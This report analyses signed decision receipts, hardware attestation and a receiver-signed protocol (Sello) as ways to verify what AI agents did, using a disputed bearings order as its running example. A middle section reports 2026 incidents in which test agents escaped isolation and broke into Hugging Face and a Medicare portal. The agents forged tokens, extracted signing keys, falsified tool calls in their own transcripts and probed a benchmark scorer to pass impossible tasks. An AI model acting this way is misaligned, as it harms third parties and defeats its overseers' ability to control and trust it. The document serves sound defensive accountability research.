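*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes a common format for such receipts. It is an individual Internet-Draft, draft-farley-acta-signed-receipts, with no formal standing. The latest version, 02, is dated 28 June 2026. Farley's own implementation is a gateway between an agent and its MCP tools. Farley lists Microsoft's toolkit as software that reads and validates these receipts but does not sign them.

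The main type of receipt records one access decision. For the bearings order it would have the following fields, some of which are optional.

| Field | Content | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | Marks the receipt as an access decision | None that matter here |
| `tool_name` | The name of the order tool | No product or quantity |
| `decision` | Allow, deny or rate-limit | Not whether the order reached B |
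| `reason` (optional) | A short code, such as one for a policy block | The gateway's own explanation |
| `agent_tier`, `required_tier` (optional) | How far the gateway trusts the agent, and the minimum for this tool | The gateway's own ratings |
| `policy_digest` (optional) | A hash of the policy in force | The reader needs the policy itself to make sense of it |
| `session_id` (optional) | A label for the session | Opaque to outsiders by design |
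| `issued_at` | The time of issue | Taken from the signer's clock |
| `issuer_id` | The signer's identifier, which must match the key identifier in the signature | Does not show who controls the key |
| `payload_digest` (optional) | The hash and size of related data, such as the order | Useful only to someone who has the data |
| `hook_latency_ms`, `tool_duration_ms` (optional) | How long the policy check and the tool took | A tool can finish without B accepting the order |
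| `sandbox_state` (optional) | Whether the agent ran in a restricted environment | Reported by the deployer's side |
| `action_ref` (optional) | A hash for matching receipts about the same action | Leaves out the order's arguments |
| `iteration_id` (optional) | A label that groups the steps of one run | The agent supplies it and may mislead |
| `verifier_sigil` (optional) | A fingerprint of the software that checked the receipt | Added after signing, so the issuer's signature can't cover it |
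| `alg`, `kid`, `sig` | The signature algorithm, the key identifier and the signature | Authenticity only |

The gateway signs the canonical form of the receipt, leaving out the signature itself. Farley requires the verifier to obtain the public key from a source outside the receipt. Otherwise a forger could write a receipt, sign it with a fresh key and enclose the matching public key. Farley added this rule after a public test of the previous version.

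For the bearings dispute, the main gap is the quantity. Farley forbids raw tool arguments in receipts, for the sake of privacy. Without the optional `payload_digest`, a receipt for 100 bearings and one for 1,000 could therefore differ only in their times and signatures. (The same field may include a preview of the first 256 characters of the data, which for a short order could be the very arguments that Farley forbids.)

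The field `action_ref` doesn't close this gap. It is a hash of the agent's identifier, the type of action, the permissions required and a timestamp:

action_ref = SHA-256(canonical form of {agentId, actionType, scopeRequired, timestamp})

Two orders that agree on those four values have the same `action_ref`, even if their quantities differ. Farley writes that the field enables "bilateral verification", but the two sides are policy engines that evaluated the same action, and A could run both.

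Farley also recommends that verifiers reject receipts more than 24 hours old by default, to protect against replay. An arbitrator examining an order months later would have to turn that rule off.

Farley objects to ordinary logs because a malicious operator can silently alter or omit entries. Signed receipts make alteration by others detectable. But an operator that runs the gateway also holds its key, and it can choose not to issue a receipt.

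### What Toraman's receipts do not claim

Toraman's draft, draft-noa-scitt-ai-agent-receipt, is more explicit about its limits. In the latest version, from August 2026, Toraman describes a receipt as a record of what the agent "was recorded as doing at the governed boundary", meaning the point where the deployer's controls handle the action. Toraman expressly does not claim that the agent acted correctly, safely or wisely, or that its inputs were accurate and complete. Toraman also does not claim that a named person approved the action beforehand, that it succeeded at a downstream machine, or that it had a physical effect, all of which this version treats separately.

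A could thus hold a valid receipt for an order that its connector changed, that B rejected or that no manager had approved. Toraman also warns that registering a receipt in a transparency log does not by itself protect an offline reader against equivocation by the log's operator. That protection requires consistency proofs and monitoring, which the draft doesn't specify.

Toraman points to separate documents for evidence of effects. One, also an Internet-Draft by Toraman, covers payments and lets a reader compare the payer's claim with a public ledger. Most purchase orders have no equivalent of a public ledger, so the comparable record for the bearings would have to come from B or the carrier.

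Toraman describes AgentROA, another Internet-Draft, as authorising the routes that agents may use rather than recording their actions. An authorisation can help show that A's agent was allowed to place orders with B, but not that it placed one.

### AgentBound's two signatures

Some receipts have two signatures, which can look like agreement between a sender and a receiver. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) describes AgentBound, a framework that uses such receipts. It checks each proposed action against the permissions delegated to the agent, a set of behavioural rules signed by the owner, and a "site action contract", which classifies the action's risk on the target site and whether it is reversible. The strictest of the three verdicts applies. The agent then signs a receipt, and "the service" countersigns the receipt, the agent's signature and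 the decision.

The service is AgentBound's enforcement service, which intercepts the action before it goes out. Kaul and colleagues treat the site that receives the action as a separate party, which signs nothing in their receipt protocol. The receipt identifies the version of the site's contract that applied, but the contract predates the action. AgentBound also generates the receipt as soon as it evaluates the action, so the receipt can't include the site's response.

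The second signature is still worth having because an agent that someone has taken over can't produce a valid receipt on its own. Each receipt also identifies the exact versions of the rules, so an auditor can retrieve them and rerun the decision. In an example from Kaul and colleagues, an agent tries to launch an advertising campaign. The delegated permissions allow it, but the owner's rules require review, so the decision is "review" and a person has to approve. An auditor could confirm that the rules led to this decision, but not whether anyone approved the campaign or whether the advertising site launched it. Rerunning the rules would also give the same verdict if the original inputs were false, for instance if AgentBound had recorded the wrong risk category.

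All of this assumes that every action passes through the enforcement service and that nobody has compromised the service or its key. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but have not yet reported results.

### What an independent signer would add

A gateway that A runs signs its receipt either before the order leaves A's side or after receiving a reply that B has not signed. The receipt is therefore consistent with B having received an order for either 100 or 1,000. More fields or a second signature from A's side would not change this.

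Moving the key to an organisation that A doesn't control could change more, depending on what that organisation does. It can at least timestamp A's receipts. Farley describes submitting them to Rekor, a public transparency log run by the Sigstore project, which returns signed proof of when it logged each one. A could then no longer invent a receipt in June and date it to March, but it could still submit a false one in March because Rekor doesn't observe the order.

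An independent company could run the gateway instead. If the order reached that gateway already in B's format and left over an encrypted connection that ended at B's server, the company's receipt would be good evidence of what it sent to B. A could not rewrite the receipt, and a faulty connector on A's side could no longer explain the difference between 100 and 1,000. The company still could not attest to what B did with the order, or to a second order that A's agent placed through B's web shop. It would also see A's commercial traffic, and A would probably be paying it.

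Pipelock doesn't offer independent attestation yet. Waldrep has it on the roadmap but has not decided who the third party would be or how it would be related to the deployer.

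## Hardware proof of the software a deployer runs

Company A can give B better evidence without handing its gateway to an outsider, by running the gateway on hardware that proves to others which software is loaded. This is called remote attestation, and it lets B check whether the gateway is the one A promised. It is the strongest reply to the claim that outsiders cannot check a deployer's governance, because that claim depends largely on A's power to make its own gateway sign anything.

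### How a machine proves what it has loaded

RFC 9334, the IETF's architecture for remote attestation, defines several roles. The attester is the environment that has to prove something, in this case the one running A's gateway. The verifier checks the proof, and the relying party, here B, acts on the result. B can also act as the verifier or leave that job to a specialist it trusts. The endorser is the hardware's maker, whose keys anchor the proof. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) applies these roles to AI models and gives Amazon and Intel as examples of endorsers. It is an individual Internet-Draft, version 02 of July 2026, with no formal standing.

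For A's gateway, attestation would work as follows:

1. A starts the gateway in a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system and A's administrators.
2. As the environment loads, the hardware hashes the code. The result is the measurement, and changing one byte of the code changes it.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before.
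4. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement and the nonce, using a key that software can't extract and that the maker has certified.
5. The verifier traces the signature back to the maker's root key, checks that the nonce is its own, and compares the measurement with the value it expects for this software.
6. B receives the verdict and decides whether to accept orders from the gateway.

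Without the nonce, A could run honest code once, keep the signed report and present it again after changing the gateway.

An ordinary signature can't prove what software a deployer runs. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a preprint that proposes a Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) point out that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model on a tampered machine.

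### Tying the signing key to the code

The six steps show B that the right code is running somewhere. B also needs to know that this code signed the receipt for its order. Tsyrulnikov describes how to make that link for software that runs a model, and the same method would work for a gateway.

The software generates its signing key inside the protected environment and puts the public half into the report that the hardware signs. Amazon's Nitro system has a field for such data. Intel's equivalent, TDX, leaves room for only 64 bytes, so the software fills them with a hash of several values:

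SHA-512(label ‖ platform ‖ version ‖ connection key ‖ receipt key ‖ nonce ‖ optional evidence)

B recomputes this hash from the values it received and compares it with the one in the report. If they match, B can trace the receipt to the key, the key to the measurement, and the measurement to a particular build of the gateway, so B knows which policy engine signed the receipt. If A rewrites the gateway to record 100 bearings when it sends 1,000, the measurement changes and B can reject the receipts.

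B has to check the link as well as the signature and the report's hash. Otherwise, an attacker who has extracted a signing key could attach receipts signed with it to a report from a different machine without B noticing. Tsyrulnikov also forbids any other use of the key, so that nobody can pass off a signature made for another purpose as a receipt.

### Closing the ways around the gateway

An attested gateway proves nothing about orders that bypass it. One remedy is to run the agent inside the protected environment as well. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe one such design, the Trusted Agent Platform by Bodea and colleagues, which runs several agents in one protected virtual machine. A policy layer handles every tool call, model query and network request, and records each one in a tamper-evident log.

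*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) adds a control in the operating system's kernel that checks a signed token whenever the agent opens a file, makes a network connection or starts a program. Without this control, a compromised agent could ask for permission and then ignore the answer. Zou and colleagues also proposed kernel controls, but B could not verify them because A ran the kernel. If the hardware measures the kernel along with the gateway, B can verify both.

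A could still run a second agent on an ordinary computer, and measuring the first machine would not reveal it. B can protect itself by refusing orders that lack a receipt from a gateway it recognises. Every order B accepts would then have passed the known checks, but B's rule gives no assurance about orders that A's agents place with less demanding suppliers.

### Code that the receiver can judge

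The verifier needs an expected value to compare the measurement with. If A wrote the gateway itself and keeps the source secret, B learns from a match only that A hasn't changed the program since declaring it. B learns much more if the source is public and anyone can compile it into exactly the same bytes.

Known code can also have bugs. Kurtz and Krawiecka note that the assurance is only as good as the evaluation someone did before endorsing the code.

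The rules need separate proof because a policy engine usually loads them from a file. Microsoft's toolkit allows every action if it has no policy files, so a gateway running an engine like that could produce a correct measurement and still block nothing. The receipts in Tsyrulnikov's draft have a field for the policy version, but the deployer assigns that label. A would have to include the policy in the measured software or add the policy's hash to the hardware's report. Intel's TDX has registers that software can extend while it runs, which would suit the second method.

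### Who has the machine

Attestation can't be trusted if the hardware it relies on is compromised. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated attacks that defeat the protections of current Intel and AMD server processors when the attacker has physical access to the machine. Tsyrulnikov accepts that a hardware flaw voids any claim about where a receipt came from, and relies on the platform's own verifiers to stop trusting compromised machines.

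Physical access matters more here than it usually does with this technology. A company that rents a protected environment normally wants to keep its data from the cloud provider. In the bearings dispute, A is the suspect, and the server may be in A's own building. B therefore has better reason to trust the report if the gateway runs in a data centre that A's staff can't enter. With Amazon's Nitro, B would be relying on Amazon both to make the hardware and to guard it.

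### Attesting the platform and attesting behaviour

Kurtz and Krawiecka distinguish attestation of the platform (the "substrate") from attestation of behaviour. For a program that always does the same thing with the same input, proving which code ran comes close to proving how it behaved. This doesn't work for an agent, because its actions emerge from a model's reasoning and nobody can specify them when the hardware takes the measurement. A verified machine can therefore run an agent that orders ten times as many bearings as it should. Kurtz and Krawiecka regard attestation of behaviour as an open problem.

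This distinction favours attesting the gateway over the agent. A policy engine is a fixed set of rules, so if B knows the engine, the policy and the order, B can work out what the decision should have been. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues that shows the danger of leaving such checks to the model. In one run, two agents agreed to skip authentication in one direction, although their stated policy required it in both.

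Kurtz and Krawiecka also suggest including an agent's tools in the measurement, which could work if the set of tools is fixed at start-up. B could then verify, for example, that the agent had only a search tool and an order tool. They call the idea speculative and note that harmless tools may be dangerous in combination.

An agent on attested hardware can acquire new tools while it runs without invalidating its credentials. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) therefore includes a hash of the agent's complete set of tools in each certificate. If the set changes, the hash no longer matches and the agent loses access until somebody authorises it again. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so a vendor could change what the tool does without changing the hash.

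### Checking that the declared model ran

An attested gateway doesn't prove which model wrote the order. An owner who pays for a particular model, or an insurer that approved one, may want to know whether the deployer used it. Zhou considers hardware attestation the strongest way to find out, but says most model providers don't offer it. A cryptographic proof of the model's whole computation wouldn't need special hardware, but takes about 120 seconds per interaction. Zhou's experiments therefore test a less demanding substitute, rerunning the declared model on the recorded input and comparing the outputs.

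The comparison gives the share of positions at which two texts have the same character. Zhou ran 100 prompts ten times each on nine models from seven providers, with the sampling temperature at zero to make the outputs as repeatable as possible. (That should come to 9,000 calls, but Zhou reports 5,400.) Repeated outputs had an average match of 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. Across all nine models, the average was 0.538 between outputs from the same model and 0.114 between outputs from different providers' models.

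A single comparison is therefore weak evidence. At the best threshold Zhou found for this score, the rates of missed substitutions and false alarms add up to about 43%. Using several prompts together works better. When Zhou planted backdoors in three small open models by fine-tuning them, replay with ten prompts detected the altered versions about 99% of the time. These results apply to software replay and don't measure how well hardware attestation works.

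Zhou also calculates how much a substitute model could get away with. Suppose it differs noticeably from the declared model on a fraction p of prompts. The chance that it passes n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the auditor accepts a risk α of being wrong, passing all n checks gives the bound:

p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

With α at 1%, 50 passed checks limit p to about 9%, and 500 checks limit it to about 0.9%. The auditor must draw the prompts at random from the agent's real work, and the deployer must not recognise them. Otherwise the deployer could use the declared model for the checks and a cheaper one for everything else.

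The bound is useful for periodic audits but not for a single disputed order. If A's agent places 10,000 orders, 0.9% of them is 90 orders. The score also gives every character the same weight. If the declared model would have ordered 900 bearings and the substitute ordered 100, the two texts could differ by one character and pass any test that doesn't require an exact match.

If one agent in a chain can't be replayed reliably, replaying the next one shows only that it handled its input correctly, not that the input was right. Zhou proves that this breaks verification for every later agent.

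### What an attested inference receipt binds

Each of Tsyrulnikov's hardware-based receipts covers one use of a model inside a trusted execution environment and is signed with the key described above. A receipt has 16 required fields and two optional ones, and Tsyrulnikov sorts the fields by how a reader can check them.

| Check available to the reader | Main fields | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with a copy the reader already has | Hashes of the model files, the request and the response; an optional nonce | Don't prove that the model produced this response from this request |
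| Compare with the verified hardware report | Hash of the report; measurements of the software | The report usually dates from start-up, not from this use of the model |
| None | Time, model name and version, policy version, sequence number, security mode | Only the signing software's word |

The hash of the model files doesn't by itself prove that the software loaded them. A reader has to know the measured code well enough to be sure it hashes the files it uses. The timestamp is also less reliable than it looks, because on Amazon's platform the protected environment takes the time from the host machine.

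The current version covers only the main processor, not the graphics processors on which most large language models run. A receipt from a machine with both kinds of processor therefore doesn't show that the graphics processor was protecting the model or the data. According to Kurtz and Krawiecka, the Trusted Agent Platform does extend its protection to graphics processors.

The nonce proves freshness to whoever issued it, but it helps less in a later dispute because an arbitrator months afterwards cannot know when it was issued. In the bearings case, either the receipt or the model provider's copy of the call could help show what A's model wrote, if somebody kept the response.

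### Binding a model to the owner's permission

The scheme in Nelson's draft ties the model to what the owner authorised. It is also an individual draft without formal standing, and the latest version, 10, dates from June 2026. The owner signs a receipt that sets out what the agent may do, and the deployer commits to a model configuration for that receipt. The commitment is a hash of five values:

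SHA-256(model name ‖ model version ‖ hash of the system prompt ‖ hash of the settings ‖ hash of the receipt)

Immediately before the agent acts, the software computes the hash again and blocks the action if the hash has changed. Nelson treats a new version under an unchanged model name as an update by the model's provider. By default, the agent then stops until the owner approves. A changed model name, prompt or configuration counts as malicious substitution, and the block is permanent.

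The hash leaves out the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A deployer that swapped the weights but kept the name and version would produce the same hash. Elsewhere in the draft, Nelson describes a separate measurement that includes a hash of the model. The agent's runtime computes this measurement from its own parameters, so a reader still has to establish that the runtime reports it accurately. If A rents its model from a remote provider, hardware on A's side can't measure the weights.

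Nelson's full profile requires hardware attestation, which the prototype only simulates in software, so it does not yet meet that profile. The prototype's 1,305 passing tests show that its checks work as programmed, but not that a dishonest deployer would fail those checks.

### The bearings order with an attested gateway

Suppose A's gateway passes every check. B recognises its code and policy, the signing key belongs to the gateway, and a cloud provider has custody of the server. The gateway's receipt is for 100 bearings. The arbitrator can rule out the versions of h₂ in which A altered the logger or forged the entry. If nothing on A's side handles the order after the gateway, the arbitrator can also conclude that the gateway sent B an order for 100, and an outsider can therefore check A's governance.

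The receipt doesn't rule out a second order for 1,000 bearings through B's web shop. It also doesn't show whether the order for 100 arrived, whether B's staff entered it correctly, or how many bearings the carrier delivered.

A also decides which receipts the arbitrator sees. It could show the receipt for 100 and withhold a later one for 1,000, both signed by the same honest gateway. The sequence numbers in Tsyrulnikov's format would not expose this because, like a hash chain, they don't reveal a missing last entry. The count also restarts whenever the software does.

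*Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026), another individual draft, specifies a simpler signed receipt that needs no special hardware. It refers readers to platform attestation for proof that the claimed model ran. To detect omitted decisions, it calls for "reconciliation against a record the issuer does not produce", which B has for any order that went through the web shop.

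## Which side noticed the agent intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, two companies had to do this kind of reconciliation by hand after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other organisations. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was testing them. OpenAI was therefore both deployer and owner, and Hugging Face was an unwilling receiver. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first but didn't know whose agents they were. In an earlier intrusion, at an Australian government portal, OpenAI found the evidence in its own records, and the receiver seems to have noticed nothing until OpenAI sent an email.

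### What Hugging Face could see

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, places the discovery earlier that week. The company's monitoring system uses language models to sort through routine security data from its servers, and several signals together revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, so it had noticed them by then.

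Three days later it could describe the intruder's route through its systems and the credentials the intruder had touched. It could also tell from the thousands of rapid actions that an automated agent system was responsible. It did not know which model the agents used, or even whether the model was commercial or one that anybody can download.

Much of this evidence came from outside Hugging Face's own servers. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved logs that the agents had left on a third party's machine. It reconstructed the actions from these logs, then matched them to its own platform logs. The best receiver-side record was therefore partly a record of the sender's activity, and Hugging Face had it only because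 the agents had worked from a machine outside OpenAI.

Hugging Face also had difficulty analysing the logs because the agents had encrypted many of their commands and the commercial models it first tried refused to process attack data. It finished the work with an open model on its own computers.

### What only OpenAI's records held

The most detailed outside account of OpenAI's records is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs, including the models' written reasoning, and a copy of a message board where the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

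OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. Hugging Face could see none of this, and the summary of its timeline referred to "the agent" in the singular.

The agents' reasoning in the transcripts also gives evidence of their motive but does not settle it. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, and Hugging Face inferred that they had come to steal the solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Many already believed that their tasks were impossible and had worked out the strings that counted as correct answers, but they lacked a way to make those answers look legitimate. However,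 OpenAI's report of the same day still describes an attempt to steal solutions.

These records also had faults. Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and they gave no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command but a different command ran. METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique, but it could not exclude subtler cases. If OpenAI had signed the transcripts as its software wrote them, the signatures would have covered the false entries too.

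OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless they use a different log from the one METR received. METR treated its transcripts as the real ones.

METR's investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI set the date range, selected and supplied the data, and could remove non-public information from the text. METR also had AI agents do much of the reading. These agents ran on one of the two models under investigation, and METR warns that they made mistakes. Its findings are still better evidence than OpenAI's account alone, because METR saw unredacted transcripts and got more data when it pointed out gaps. OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records also agree on at least one point. The transcripts show the intruding agents losing access to Hugging Face on 13 July, the date Hugging Face gives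 for cutting them off.

### How the two companies matched their records

OpenAI had signs of trouble before the intrusion. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected unusual network activity in its research environment. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and to agents using an internal server as a message board, but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, a second alert led them to an administrator-level compromise of that server. They took it offline, and cyber evaluations resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI, the sender, had records of the early stages, but nobody there had yet connected them with an outside victim.

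The connection came after Hugging Face went public, and OpenAI gives this sequence:

1. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
2. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.
3. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity inside its own research systems. OpenAI saw no link to Hugging Face at the time.
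4. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them.
5. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them, because its own investigation had shown that the attacker took them.

Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account. Together with the credentials, these were three matches between records that the companies had gathered separately. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs much the same ending from an OpenAI conference talk: the company learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that no longer worked.

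Hugging Face's evidence therefore included a pointer to OpenAI. It's unclear whether anyone at Hugging Face had noticed the server's name before 20 July or recognised whose server it was. Even if someone had, the name alone would have been weak evidence, since an attacker can route traffic through somebody else's server. The stolen credentials were stronger evidence because OpenAI had found them independently.

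In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the 19 July alert, but by the company's later account, that alert concerned actions against OpenAI's own systems that played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face had stopped that intrusion six days before the alert. If either the alert or Hugging Face's disclosure had been missing, the match might have taken much longer.

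### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, the sender noticed the intrusion. On 18 June, an agent running on an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of it in August and emailed a publicly listed government address on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI found the intrusion while reviewing past runs after the Hugging Face attack, so Hugging Face's detection of that attack in July indirectly led to the Australian discovery.

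Services Australia, the agency that operates Medicare, does not appear to have noticed the breach of its portal before OpenAI emailed about it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. This is testimony from the deployer, not a finding by the inquiry or a forensic report from the agency, but it is fairly credible. The government has named no earlier alert of its own, and Kwon had little to gain by conceding that the agency depended on OpenAI to find out.

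Kwon also told the hearing that OpenAI did not notify the agency as soon as it knew because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it now thinks it better to notify with partial information. In the meantime, the sender's good records were of no use to the agency. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI told the committee it would welcome.

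By then OpenAI agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents. Information Age reports that the review covers around 50 petabytes of material and costs over US$500,000 a day. A deployer can find intrusions that the victims missed, but few deployers could afford a search on this scale, and an ordinary company's purchasing agent may not leave such detailed transcripts.

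### Anthropic's incidents, and the dates compared

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has also reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks, according to METR's account in The Decoder. Information Age writes that Anthropic's agents hacked other organisations' websites.

At the October hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that the company had found no such cases involving Australian government websites. Outsiders cannot repeat the company's search. The table below gives the dates for Hugging Face and Medicare.

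| Incident | Date of the event | When the receiver knew | When the deployer knew | Source of the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July, but not whose agents they were | 20 July | Credentials, a server name and a third-party account that appeared in both companies' investigations |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | September, apparently from OpenAI's email of the 10th | August | OpenAI's review of past runs |

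This table cannot give a detection rate because it omits any intrusion that neither side noticed. It includes Hugging Face because the receiver was watching, and Medicare because the deployer went back and looked. There are certainly more cases. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically.

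The two cases may have differed because an agent that quietly reads data is easier to mistake for ordinary traffic, however good the receiver's logs are. The agents at Hugging Face took thousands of actions and spread through several internal systems, while the agent at Medicare read some statistics in a breach that Kwon called "not super-sophisticated".

The cases are also an imperfect guide to the bearings dispute. Company B knows it received an order, since it runs a service for taking orders, and the argument is about the quantity. Hugging Face and Services Australia had to notice the intrusion before they could ask what had happened. The cases are therefore better evidence about security monitoring than about records of normal business between organisations.

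### Would a receiver's signature have helped?

None of these incidents tested signed receipts, so the answer has to come from asking which step a signature would have changed.

Signed records would probably not have changed detection in either case. Hugging Face found the intrusion by comparing signals in unsigned data, and signing each entry would not have made any of them look more suspicious. If the Medicare portal had signed a record of every file it released on 18 June, the record for OpenAI's agent would have gone unread with the others.

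If Hugging Face had sent OpenAI a single receipt confirming the ExploitGym agents' activity, it would have alerted OpenAI, which had meant to keep them off the internet. But the agents used other people's credentials, so Hugging Face would presumably have sent the receipt to the account holders instead. An alert account holder might have reported an upload they never made, which could have led to earlier detection, but an unsigned notification would have served that purpose just as well.

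The receiver's signature would have added little to attribution, because it shows only that the records came from Hugging Face, which nobody doubted. Hugging Face needed evidence that tied the activity to OpenAI. A signature from OpenAI on each request would have provided it, but agents that have escaped their sandbox are unlikely to attach one. The companies made the match by comparing specific details, and it took them less than a day because both were willing to talk. An uncooperative deployer could have kept silent about the credentials it found, even if the receiver had signed its records.

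A signature could have mattered as later proof. OpenAI admitted responsibility within a day of the match, so Hugging Face didn't need to persuade it. If OpenAI had instead disputed what its agents did, entries signed before 20 July and timestamped by someone outside Hugging Face would have shown that Hugging Face hadn't changed its account after learning who was responsible. Such a dispute is plausible, since Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Hugging Face's signature on the logs recovered from the third party's machine, though, could show only what the company had recovered and preserved, not whether the agents' logs were accurate.

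An intrusion can also reach the signing key. OpenAI reports that its agents obtained signing material from Hugging Face's production systems and used it to forge an access token. They also extracted a signing key from one of OpenAI's internal servers. If Hugging Face had kept a receipt-signing key where the agents could reach it, a valid signature from that weekend would prove very little. Even if the agents couldn't reach the key, they could have used the compromised servers to submit false entries for signing.

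In the Medicare intrusion, the most important thing to prove is what the agent took. OpenAI says the agent accessed no personal health records. The Australian government could check this without relying on OpenAI's transcripts if it had a log from June of the files the portal released. An unsigned log would be enough for the government's own purposes. A signature and an outside timestamp would matter if the government had to convince a court, or OpenAI, that nobody had edited the log since. Either kind of log would help only if the agency had kept it until September, when it first had a reason to check it.

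## Sello, a protocol in which the receiving service signs

A receiver's log helps an outsider only if the receiver keeps it and agrees to show it. *Notarized Agents*, a May 2026 preprint by Juan Figuera, proposes Sello, a protocol meant to remove this dependence on the receiver. The service that an agent calls signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public transparency log.

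Figuera designed Sello for an owner who has reason to distrust the deployer. In the chair example, the school is the owner, the software company runs the agent, and the furniture supplier receives the order. The company might report an order for forty chairs when the agent ordered four hundred, or leave an order out of its report. Sello is meant to give the school a record that the company didn't write.

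### The adversary and the four properties

Figuera's adversary controls both the agent and its deployer. It can change or delete anything in the company's logs and send whatever it likes to the supplier or the transparency log. It does not have the supplier's private key, so any receipt it forges will fail the signature check unless it also breaks into the supplier's systems.

Sello combines four properties:

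- The receiving service signs the receipt with its own key.
- The service encrypts the receipt to the owner's public key, which it finds in the agent's authorisation token.
- The service publishes the receipt in a Merkle log whose checkpoints independent witnesses co-sign.
- The owner can find the receipts using a value computed from the token.

An authorisation token is a string, signed by an issuer, that the agent presents to show what it may do. The issuer has to be independent of the software company. If the company ran the issuer, it could put its own encryption key in the token, and the school couldn't read any of the receipts. The school also relies on a registry for the supplier's public key, on the witnesses, and on the supplier to record the order truthfully.

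### One order through the protocol

The supplier's side of an order works as follows:

1. The agent sends the order with its token, and the supplier verifies the issuer's signature on the token.
2. The supplier enters the order in its database, or refuses it under its own rules.
3. The supplier writes the receipt body, which includes the type of action, the time, and SHA-256 hashes of the order and of its response.
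4. It takes the school's public key from the token and encrypts the body to that key with HPKE (Hybrid Public Key Encryption), a standard method.
5. It adds an unencrypted header with an identifier for its signing key, a hash of the token and the address of the log. It then signs the header and the encrypted body together.
6. It submits the result to a log named in the token or, if the token names none, to one it chooses.
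7. The log returns an inclusion proof.

The token carries the owner's key because the agent is under suspicion. If the supplier asked the agent for the school's key, a compromised agent could give it a different one. Figuera found no earlier scheme that uses a token this way. The closest, an internet standard called DPoP, ties a token to a key used for signing rather than encryption.

To retrieve the receipt, the school does the following:

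1. It hashes the exact bytes of the token, which gives the same value as in the header.
2. It asks each log it trusts for entries with that value.
3. For each entry, it checks that the log's address matches the one in the header, and verifies the inclusion proof against a root that witnesses have co-signed.
4. It looks up the supplier's public key in the registry and verifies the signature.
5. It decrypts the body with its private key and reads it.

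The receipt is valid only if every check succeeds. Decryption also depends on the header, which includes the signer's key identifier, so it would fail if another service copied the encrypted body and signed it under its own identifier to claim the order.

The receipt contains only a hash of the order, so the school needs a copy of the order to check against it. If the company produces an order for 40 chairs and its hash doesn't match, the supplier signed for something else. The hash doesn't show what that was, but the school could change 40 to 400 in the same order, hash it again and see whether it matches.

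Sello receipts could also expose orders that the company left out of its log. Auditors look for missing entries by starting from independent sources, such as third parties' confirmations, and tracing them into the books. Zhao notes that, by default, there is no independent record to compare with an agent's log. The supplier's receipts would provide one, and an auditor could look for receipts that have no matching entry in the company's log.

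The opposite mismatch, where a call appears in the agent's log but has no receipt, is harder to interpret. Figuera takes this to mean that either the agent is lying or the service is colluding. But the service might not use Sello, or the receipt log might have failed to return the receipt.

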